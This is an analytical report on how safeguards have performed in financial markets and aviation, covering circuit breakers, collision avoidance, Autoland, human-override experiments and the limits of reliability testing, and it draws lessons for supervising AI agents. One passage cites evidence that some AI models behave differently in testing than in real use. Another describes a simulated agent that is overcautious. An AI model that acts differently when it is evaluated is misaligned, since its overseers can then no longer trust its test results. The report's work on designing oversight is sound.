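No official investigation published since the start of 2025 appears to have found that a learned component caused a failure in trading or aviation. During the November ground stop, some people suspected SMART. Its maker and the FAA denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The later account of the router supports their denial.

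The absence of a case is weak evidence that learned components are safe. Few of them are authorized to place an order or move an aircraft, so they have had few opportunities to cause a disaster alone. Official reports are also slow to appear. The final findings on Knight, Citigroup, Überlingen and the British failure took 14 to 25 months, so a report on an AI failure in the summer of 2026 might not appear until 2028. A firm that loses money because of an error in its model also has no general duty to disclose it.

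The lessons about order checks apply readily to AI, but it is less certain that the lessons about people do. A trader who approves an AI agent's proposals all day may come to treat them as Citigroup's trader treated the pop-up, or may be more careful because the proposals come from a machine. Neither regulator's notice contains evidence on which is more likely.

The British case is the least applicable to AI. FPRSA-R stopped because its rules led to a contradiction, and engineers could eventually find the flight plan and the lines of code responsible. A trained model given the same plan would probably have produced a route anyway, and a controller would have had to notice that it was wrong. Investigators could explain the mistake afterwards only if the operator had kept the exact version of the model and the data it had received.

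## How safeguards have performed in service

Exchanges, air forces and air traffic agencies also record the times when safeguards worked, which accident investigators do not. The safeguards in these records are all conventional software, or people following its commands, and none has a learned component.

Safeguards are hard to evaluate because no one can observe what would have happened without them. Suppose prices swing by 2% a minute before an exchange halts trading and 1% a minute after the halt. The halt may have calmed traders, but halts begin at the most volatile moments, and calmer ones usually follow anyway. Counts of lives saved by aviation safeguards similarly depend on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

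### The morning of 24 August 2015

American share prices fell steeply when the market opened on Monday 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, compares that morning's trading with ordinary days. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9.35 am but had risen above its opening price by 9.40.

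The moving price bands of Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of assets. Those 327 products averaged about three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

Dealers price a fund by adding up the prices of what it holds. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so dealers were unsure what many funds were worth. The quantity of fund shares on offer near the best price was more than 90% below normal. A modest sale in such a thin market could push a fund's price out of its band, and could do so again after the five-minute pause. Late openings were not the only cause,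 since a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though Nasdaq had opened its shares on time.

The bands also failed to trigger pauses for some large falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% below their previous close soon after opening, and trading paused in only one of them. At the time, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading.

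The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because the official S&P 500 index showed a fall of only 5.2%. The index provider was still using Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the New York exchange. At current prices, the holdings of SPY, a fund that tracks the index, had fallen 8%, enough to trigger a halt.

This accident produced a rare case of a market that fell more than 7% and kept trading. It rebounded within five minutes. If the breaker had stopped trading at 9.35, many people would probably have credited the halt with the recovery. One morning can't replace a controlled comparison, and single-stock pauses were operating throughout, but the episode is a good reason to be careful with claims that a halt calmed a market.

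Exchanges later changed how trading resumes. They now wait for a stock's listing exchange to reopen it before trading it. Some also put collars on their reopening auctions. If the auction price would fall outside the collar, the exchange extends the auction and widens the collar to give more buyers and sellers time to arrive. In February 2020 exchanges stopped doubling the width of the bands for some stocks at the open and close.

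The turmoil of March 2020 partly tested the auction collars. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges and large trading firms, compared exchange-traded products with and without extendable collars. Those with the collars were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes of reopening. But the exchanges had different rules and listed different products, so differences between the products may explain some of the gap.

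### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell 5% early that afternoon. Trading resumed after the pause, and within about seven minutes the index was down 7% for the day. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds in the first half hour, after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

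The usual explanation is that traders who expected the market to close rushed to sell before it did. The MWCB Working Group quotes an SEC advisory subcommittee that saw "some evidence from China" of selling that intensified near the 7% threshold. But Chinese shares continued to fall for weeks after the regulator removed the breaker, so it did not cause the whole decline.

The US stock market's circuit breaker first triggered on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.5%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. Many people concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged selling. In 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

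In both countries, the threshold for closing the market was only two or three percentage points beyond the first threshold. A market that reopens after a 5% fall can easily lose another 2%, even without panic. Today's American thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% are much further apart.

### Four halts in March 2020

The American breaker next triggered at the start of the pandemic, four times in eight trading days.

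| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Largest fall in the S&P 500 that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.34 am | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9.35 am | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9.30 am, one second after the open | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 | 12.56 pm | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The market reopened each time and never reached the second threshold. If the thresholds had been spaced as closely as China's, a 9% fall would have closed the market for the day. Trading would then have ended early on three of the four days, assuming prices had followed the same path.

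The circuit breakers worked well. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every S&P 500 company reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. On 16 March, most companies had not completed their opening auctions when the breaker triggered, but this time the index still reflected the fall despite the late openings.

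To judge whether the halts calmed the market, the working group compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Quoted prices swung more than usual on the days with halts, but the swings soon subsided after trading resumed. The group concluded that the swings returned to January's levels. In its analysis, however, they mostly settled at the level of the other turbulent days, and only those in exchange-traded products came close to January's level.

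The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market "without causing harm". The evidence is stronger for the absence of harm, because trading in the opening and reopening auctions together was about as heavy as in January's opening auctions, which shows that buyers and sellers came back. The market might have calmed without the halts. The group's members also ran the circuit breaker or traded under it, so independent checks of their figures are more valuable.

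*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the changes in two groups over the same period. It finds that share prices became more volatile immediately after trading reopened, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares. The paper concludes that the halts helped on balance. A weakness of the study is that the breaker stopped every American share at once, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison.

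### Did prices speed up near the threshold?

Some theorists argue that prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a trading halt, because traders hurry to sell before it begins. This is known as the magnet effect. The working group rejected it for the 7% and 13% thresholds, since prices continued to fall after each halt and settled at levels that had little to do with either threshold. But the theory is about how fast prices approach a threshold, and prices could fall faster as they neared 7% and still fall further after the halt.

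Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) used detailed trade and quote data and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy looked at the same episodes and thought that the price falls were large and accelerated as prices neared the threshold. Both could be true if buyers withdrew, because fewer aggressive orders would then move prices further.

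There are few data for testing whether a magnet effect exists. The halt on 16 March came after one second of trading, and the halts on 9 and 12 March came within six minutes of the open. The only long approach to a halt was on 18 March, from about 10.45 am until 12.56 pm. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% before turning back, which is slight evidence against a strong magnet effect. Falls of 7% or more from the previous close happened on only 16 days between 1962 and the working group's report.

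### The tariff shock of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by almost 6%, about one percentage point short of triggering a trading halt. The following Monday, Pakistan's exchange stopped share trading after a 5% fall, and Japan's paused trading in stock index futures. South Korea used a narrower control called a sidecar, which delays sell orders from trading programs for five minutes and lets other trading continue.

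The sidecar comes closest to a halt for automated traders alone. But traders were reacting to the pandemic in 2020 and to tariffs in 2025, so neither episode shows whether a pause would contain selling by faulty software. In that case, 15 minutes might be enough for somebody to find the fault and switch the software off.

### How often pilots follow resolution advisories

Researchers can see how pilots respond to a resolution advisory because radar data record both the command and the aircraft's path. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski describe a study by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, that covered nine million flight hours. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), used recordings from the busy core of European airspace.

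The researchers classified only 38% of advisories as followed, and another 58% as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. The results were markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of them correctly. Slow reactions therefore explain only part of the problem.

Measured compliance depends heavily on how compliance is defined. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), a simulator study, found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A pilot who starts two seconds late and then flies perfectly does well on the first measure but fails the second.

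It is also unclear how much danger the poor responses caused. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL called its study "not well placed" to answer that question. The researchers found cases where aircraft passed with much less vertical separation because a pilot had not responded correctly, but too few to draw a statistical conclusion. International associations of pilots and controllers nevertheless called the trend alarming.

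*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine why pilots failed to comply with resolution advisories. Some may have seen the other aircraft and decided that they did not need to manoeuvre. Most pilots who did not comply would still have avoided a collision, because TCAS has to act on projected paths, and many pairs of aircraft that trigger an advisory would have missed each other anyway. This makes the harm from non-compliance hard to measure and may teach pilots that they can ignore advisories. The study also recorded an average of 50 aircraft a day flying with TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no resolution advisories.

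Airbus recommends two technical remedies, one that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and one that helps the crew fly the manoeuvre. Airbus sells both, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is consistent with the radar evidence on slow responses.

### Fighters that pull themselves up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a fighter pilot who is about to hit the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that crashes of this kind account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They usually happen because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

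Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by satellite navigation and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. It starts a recovery only "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The designers use this timing to limit nuisance activations. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision.

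An F-16 diving at 450 knots and an angle of 30 degrees loses 380 feet a second. Pulling up at five times the force of gravity takes about 600 feet. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll its wings level, Auto GCAS has to act roughly 1,000 feet above the ground. A system that acted three seconds earlier would take over at more than 2,100 feet and interrupt many attack runs that the pilot had under control, so pilots would soon want to switch it off.

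The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the higher one may include a more recent save.

Auto GCAS acts so late that a pilot has almost no time left to recover, which makes these counts more convincing than most. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes the clearest case, a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under heavy g-forces and so could not have pulled up. In another early save, reported by Air Force Magazine, the aircraft recovered itself a split second before impact during a steep strafing attack. The system probably saved that pilot too, but a conscious pilot might conceivably have pulled harder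 than the system assumed was possible.

A count of saves leaves out the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent and the times it took over needlessly. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain, but 12 saves alone cannot support that figure. Better evidence would be the rate of these crashes per flight hour in F-16s with and without the system, provided both groups flew similar missions.

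### Autoland's first real emergency

Autoland, Garmin's emergency landing system, was certified in May 2020 and has since spread to more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* also describes two automatic triggers. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, the system descends to breathable air before checking for a response. In either case, Autoland takes over if the pilot does nothing. A CAA notice lists a third trigger, a long period without any action by the pilot.

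Autoland broadcasts a distress call and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft. It then selects an airport based on weather, wind and runway length, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It cannot detect other traffic or closed runways, or follow controllers' instructions, so it depends on people on the ground to clear the way. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns.

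AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first use of Garmin Autoland in an emergency, on 20 December 2025. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio and landed near Denver, where the tower had told other pilots to hold.

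Both pilots were conscious. The operator said they chose to leave the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over. The flight therefore shows that Autoland can complete a real landing, but probably not that it saved anyone. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, calls it the only recorded real-world activation. One success in one attempt is consistent, at the usual confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so the case for trusting the system rests on its certification tests.

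Even if the pilots had been unconscious, calling the landing a save would have required a judgement about what would have happened without Autoland. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that in 2024 a passenger safely landed another model of King Air after the pilot had a cardiac arrest. If Autoland had landed that aircraft, almost everyone would have assumed that it had saved the passenger's life.

Autoland has also activated unnecessarily. Phelps, in *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation*, describes a Cirrus jet that something struck on approach to Austin, Texas. Autoland started without a command and gave its ten-second warning. Somebody cancelled it, but it started again five seconds later and had to be cancelled a second time. The pilot was unhurt and landed safely.

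### Acting alone or waiting for a person

The clearest comparison between automatic and human responses comes from March 2020, when both dealt with the same events. The stock exchanges stopped trading on an automatic message. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, halted them by hand after its staff heard the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during the delays. A minute mattered little in a sell-off that lasted weeks, but it could matter much more in a fast malfunction like Knight Capital's, where a faulty router made about 90,000 trades a minute.

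The two sets of aviation figures are not comparable, although they also seem to favour automation, since pilots are often slow to follow an advisory and Auto GCAS acts without their input. EUROCONTROL's 38% is a share of all the advisories it observed, while the Auto GCAS count includes only successes. Pritchett and Fleming compared pilot and automatic responses in their simulator. The automatic response increased full compliance overall, but it did much worse when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

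Automatic safeguards also introduce their own failures. In 2015 the market-wide breaker did not trigger because its index contained old prices. Autoland started over Austin when nobody needed it, and a person had to stop it. The records support automatic action where a person would be too slow or may be unconscious, but they do not show that automation makes better decisions when a person has time to think.

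The finding about speed applies readily to AI trading agents, but Auto GCAS is harder to copy. It can wait until the last instant to act because the terrain is mapped and engineers can calculate the pull-up. Nobody has an equivalent map for a falling market, so a safeguard for trading agents would have to act earlier and would stop more trading unnecessarily.

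## Experiments on human override and on trading halts

Many safeguards in both industries depend on somebody noticing a fault and stepping in. Service records seldom show how often people manage this, but experiments can measure it because researchers choose when the automation fails and can compare people working with and without it. In most of these experiments, the automation was an ordinary program set to make mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned components.

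### When a conflict aid fails

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of free flight, a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions about separation. Software helped the controllers detect conflicts between aircraft. They performed better and had a lower mental workload when the software was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

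The second result concerns one conflict, so it does not show that the aid did more harm than good overall. But it suggests that a qualified controller's skill is not fully available as a backup while an aid is running.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested which kinds of automation people can supervise. Their 192 participants handled simulated traffic with one or both of two tools. A highlighter marked conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while a resolver resolved them automatically. The automation failed once for each participant.

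| Tools provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | Baseline |
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighter | Highlighter | 42 points higher |

A working highlighter also helped participants notice the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. In that time, two airliners flying toward each other at 480 knots each would get more than six miles closer, which exceeds the usual separation between them.

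The last row is surprising because the highlighter leaves more of the work to the person, and people usually cope better when that kind of automation fails. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look, and so paid little attention to aircraft that weren't highlighted.

If the four groups were equal, each had 48 people. The 42-point difference would then be about 20 more people missing the failure, while the 8-point improvement would be only about four people and is much less certain. Still, the pattern is a human version of common-cause failure. A second tool helps when it works independently of the first, but makes matters worse when both fail together. Two learned tools trained on the same traffic data could easily fail together.

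### The two errors, and why people miss rare failures

A person who supervises automation can err by accepting wrong advice, which includes doing nothing when the system fails to issue an alert when it should, or by rejecting correct advice. The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of whether supervision works, because a controller can avoid the first error by rejecting all advice or the second by accepting all of it.

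Rare failures are hard to catch partly because people who search for them seldom find one. Suppose that one pair of aircraft in 50 is in conflict, and that an aid flags 95% of the conflicts and never raises a false alarm. Only about one in 980 of the unflagged pairs is then a conflict, so a controller who checks those pairs by eye has to look at about 20 times as many to find one as they would without the aid. A better aid makes missed conflicts even rarer and gives the controller less practice at finding them. In simulated air traffic control, people with better manual skill intervene faster and more accurately when automation fails, though skill explains only part of the difference between people.

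Workload also affects how well people catch an automated aid's failures. An early FAA experiment gave participants an aid that detected most but not all possible conflicts. It found no reliable sign that they searched less or missed more, although the researchers had expected both. This may be because watching the radar display was their main job. Laboratory work in the 1990s found that people missed many more failures of a monitoring aid when they had other tasks at the same time.

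*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that took over different amounts of a supervisory task. Automation improved performance on both the main task and a secondary one. Freeing people for other tasks is one of the main reasons to install an aid, but if a manager then gives staff more secondary work, they may have too little attention to spare when the aid fails.

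### How accurate an aid has to be

An inaccurate aid can still help people if it is right often enough. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies for the FAA and estimated that people with an aid did better than people without one if the aid was right more than about 65% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The studies had trained participants on the aid's errors or told them it was imperfect, so the threshold may not hold for people who think their system is always right.

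What counts as "right" is also unclear. Suppose a conflict aid examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which ten are in conflict. It flags eight of the ten, misses two and raises 12 false alarms. It is right about 98.6% of the pairs, but nearly all of those were never going to come close, and controllers don't need help with them. If the 978 pairs that the aid correctly ignored are left out, it was right about eight of the remaining 22, or 36%.

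Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. The probe passed comfortably when they counted a large set of harmless aircraft pairs, and failed when they counted none. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. A developer's claim that an AI tool is 98% accurate is therefore little evidence of whether it will help, unless the developer also states which cases the figure includes.

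### AI advice that controllers can understand

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) assesses AI agents in a simulator within a regulated framework, drawing on the training objectives that Britain's CAA sets for new controllers. This is a sensible way to test an agent's competence, but a controller supervising the agent also needs to know when it is wrong.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. Controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector and commented aloud on what they saw. The display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decisions.

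In one case Hawk was treating an aircraft as a hazard because a faster one was behind it. The controllers disagreed, since the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots and would take 25 minutes to narrow a ten-mile gap to five miles. The display had shown them that Hawk was being overcautious and about what, which they could not have learned from its instructions alone.

The controllers commented, with the researchers' encouragement, on how well the display helped them understand the agents, but no error rates were measured. A controller several hours into a shift might notice nothing odd in the same display. An explanation also omits whatever the system that produces it has missed. Hawk can display the aircraft it classes as relevant, but an aircraft it has wrongly excluded will be missing from the display, much as a failed highlighter leaves a conflict unmarked.

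European researchers have instead tried giving controllers advice that resembles their own solutions. For example, one controller might separate two aircraft by turning the slower one behind the faster, while another might change an altitude. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied whether matching a controller's style makes them more willing to accept automation. The thesis drew partly on MUFASA, a project in SESAR, the EU's air traffic modernisation programme. Later SESAR research combined personalised advice with explanations, and *Solution space path planning* (2026) continues work on route-planning software designed around the controller.

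Making controllers more willing to accept advice is a reasonable aim if they are rejecting good advice only because it is unfamiliar. But familiar advice may look right even when it is wrong. In an invented example, a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which five are wrong. With the standard version, a controller rejects 15 good recommendations and accepts two bad ones. With the personalised version, the controller rejects two good recommendations and accepts four bad ones. Mistakes fall from 17 to six, but the personalised version is more dangerous if rejecting good advice causes a minute's delay and accepting bad advice can put two aircraft on converging paths.

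The same test would suit the FAA's SMART tool. The FAA would need to know how often managers refuse the tool's bad recommendations, not just their overall refusal rate.

### Laboratory markets with trading halts

In an experiment, researchers can run the same market with and without a trading halt, which they can't do with a real market. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999, published in a journal in 2001), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman set up nine markets of eight traders each. Nearly all the traders were master's students at Georgia Tech. They bought and sold certificates that paid dividends, in periods of up to three minutes, and kept a tenth of their profits.

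Three markets had no halts. In three others, a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market for the rest of the period. Some traders received private information about the dividends in the middle period of each cycle.

How far prices strayed from the certificates' expected value depended on whether some traders knew more than others. Halts made no significant difference. But the threat of closure made people trade faster, with 39% more trades for each second the market was open than in markets without halts. One trader recalled that he had "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". The 30-second halts had no such effect, and nobody in those markets reported speeding up.

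This is some of the best evidence for the magnet effect, and it links the effect to market closures. It supports the usual criticism of China's 2016 circuit breaker, which closed the market for the day soon after its first pause. It gives less reason to worry about America's 15-minute halts.

The second experiment, reported in *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002), was less favourable to short halts. In each period there was a 50% chance that anyone had private information, and the traders were not told whether anyone did. When no one did, the certificate's expected value was $5, so a price far from $5 meant that traders were mistakenly inferring private information from each other's orders.

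| When nobody had private information | Closure for the period | 30-second halt | No halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later trades at least 10% away from $5 | 10.7% | 52.3% | 4.9% |
| Periods in which traders overreacted, out of 24 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause gave traders time to dwell on irrelevant information and convince themselves that someone had information they lacked. They call the failure of halts to restrain prices unequivocal, which seems too strong. Each column is based on only three groups of eight people, and one group's mistaken belief can affect many trades in a row. When they compared whole sessions, the difference between the three kinds of market was just short of the usual significance level (p = 0.064).

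Halts can help if useful news arrives while trading is stopped. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, put 80 undergraduates in markets of four. Each student held a share that would pay 20 points if a financial shock proved harmless. If the shock was real, everybody still holding a share had to sell. The four shares sold for eight, six, four and two points, in that order, so a seller earned more by selling before the others.

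A student who waits gets at least two points. If *p* is the probability that the shock is real, waiting is therefore worth at least 20(1 − *p*) + 2*p* points. This is more than the eight points from selling first whenever *p* is below two-thirds. In the markets with good information and no halts, *p* averaged only 58% at the first sale, when waiting was worth at least 9.6 points. Risk aversion may partly explain why students sold so early.

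A new signal about the shock arrived every four seconds. Signals were right 67.5% of the time in some markets and 53% in others. In markets with halts, two attempts to sell within three seconds stopped trading for ten seconds, long enough for two more signals to arrive.

With the better signals, halts raised the share of the maximum value that students obtained by 6.7 percentage points. With the poor ones, halts lowered it by 5.6 points, and the first sale came about three seconds earlier than in markets without halts. This loss shrank to 2.4 points in the second half of the sessions and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that halts help when information is good is stronger than the evidence that they hurt when it is poor.

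The two sets of experiments are fairly compatible. Ackert and colleagues gave traders a pause but no new information, whereas Magnani and Munro gave them news. If an exchange halts trading because an algorithm has malfunctioned, the useful step may be to find out which firm's orders were faulty and announce it before trading resumes. A fifteen-minute halt without an explanation could lead other traders to conclude that someone has very bad news.

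Time pressure is not always harmful. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, found that laboratory prices were less volatile and closer to fundamental value when participants had to forecast under high time pressure, because they used simpler rules. Simpler rules may help people forecast a price, but they are less likely to help somebody who has five seconds to decide whether an AI agent has sold the wrong company's shares, since that person needs to look something up.

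### Approval, veto or limits set in advance

Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an AI agent does. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each order can approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day without a break, while an algorithm that sends 20 orders a second produces that many in under two and a half minutes. Breeden also said that in payments, people still carry out the transactions that AI agents recommend, but companies are working to automate that step.

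Pilots' representatives say that people must remain the sole decision-makers, at least in the cockpit. In an older report, the US National Academies gave a more modest reason to keep controllers responsible for traffic. They argued that some system failures and human errors are inevitable, and that errors need not do much damage if they can be caught and corrected. A person may also have information that the system lacks, and somebody has to be accountable for the outcome.

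The experiments slightly weaken both the case for removing people and the case for relying on them. People do catch errors that automation makes, so removing them would leave more errors uncaught. But they catch fewer than their formal authority suggests. The Citigroup trader had the authority to act on hundreds of warnings but dismissed them with one click. Much of the disagreement is about which decisions a person should make, and each answer leads to a different design.

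Having a person approve each action suits decisions that are few, slow and hard to reverse, such as letting an agent trade a new kind of instrument. If the reviewer is absent, nothing happens, which is an advantage in trading. The reviewer needs a source of information besides the agent's own account, because an agent that has misread a news story will give a fluent explanation based on the misreading. The system could also occasionally show reviewers a deliberate error, and block it if they approve it. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. These tests keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop looking for them, and they measure how many the reviewers catch.

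Supervision with a veto can handle many more actions, but it requires more human attention, because an action goes ahead if the supervisor is busy or asleep. Bowden and colleagues' results suggest that such a supervisor needs an alarm that works independently of the automation. A veto is a poor choice where the harm is complete before a person can react, and EASA is right to ask whether the supervisor's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

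Setting limits in advance lets people decide while they have time to think. For example, a risk manager might decide on Monday that an agent may sell at most $20 million of one company's shares, and software would enforce the limit on Friday even if nobody noticed a problem. The weakness is that nobody judges whether a trade within the limit makes sense.

A trading agent is probably best controlled by having a person approve its mandate, software enforce its limits, and a supervisor step in when an independent alarm goes off. People then decide what the agent may do, but no longer approve each order. Air traffic controllers issue instructions slowly enough for a person to consider each one, so there is much less reason to give up human approval there. But a system that waits for an absent controller is dangerous because the aircraft keep moving.

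### From the simulator to real operations

The direction of these results probably carries over to real operations better than their size. Even among qualified controllers, an aid helped when it was right and could hurt when it was wrong, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a novice's mistake. Misses could be more common in real operations than in simulators, because simulator participants often expect something to go wrong before the session ends, whereas a controller may work for years without seeing a particular failure.

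Other differences work in the opposite direction. Real controllers have colleagues beside them, years of training, far more at stake than participants do, and TCAS as a backup. It is unclear which set of differences matters more, so a figure such as 42 percentage points should not be used directly in a safety calculation.

A simulator also has to reproduce the whole failure. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX left out the alarms that accompanied the real fault, and pilots took longer to respond than the company had assumed. Breeden points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing and in real life. If so, people could practise supervising an agent that acts somewhat differently when they have to stop it in real use.

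The laboratory markets were less realistic than the controllers' simulators. Eight students traded one kind of certificate for small sums, and their halts lasted 30 seconds. Magnani and Munro warn that their experiment may add very little to the debate about algorithmic trading, because they studied how people behave in a run. A conventional algorithm has no equivalent of panic before a halt or worry during one unless its designers have built it in. In a market dominated by algorithms, the value of a halt would depend mostly on what the firms' staff do to their systems before trading resumes.

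## What can be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones that have never occurred, whereas experiments and service records cover only observed situations. However, a proof guarantees nothing in situations where an assumption is false. Aviation researchers have proved useful results about conventional safeguards and some small neural networks. Economists have proved theorems about trading halts, but those concern idealised investors and involve no machine learning.

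### The limit of testing

Proof is attractive because testing reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some value, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

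Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that a system meets it would take three billion hours without such a failure. Even a fleet of 1,000 airliners would need about 1,000 years to fly that long. If engineers changed the software during that time, the count would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as programmers fix bugs. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000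 years.

The same formula applies to trading. An algorithm that runs for 250 trading days without a serious fault has a fault rate below about 1.2% a day, which still allows three serious faults a year. If the firm retrains the model every week, each version has only five days of evidence. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

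Engineers have tried to get around the limit by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program were run on a million inputs, and failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

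Testing cannot show that two versions of a very reliable program fail independently. Suppose independent versions would fail together once in ten billion hours. Even if the two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce a joint failure.

### The switching rule

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out a design called the Simplex architecture in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (described in Crenshaw, 2008). It pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simpler one when necessary. This is the basis of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a trusted backup before the system breaks a safety limit.

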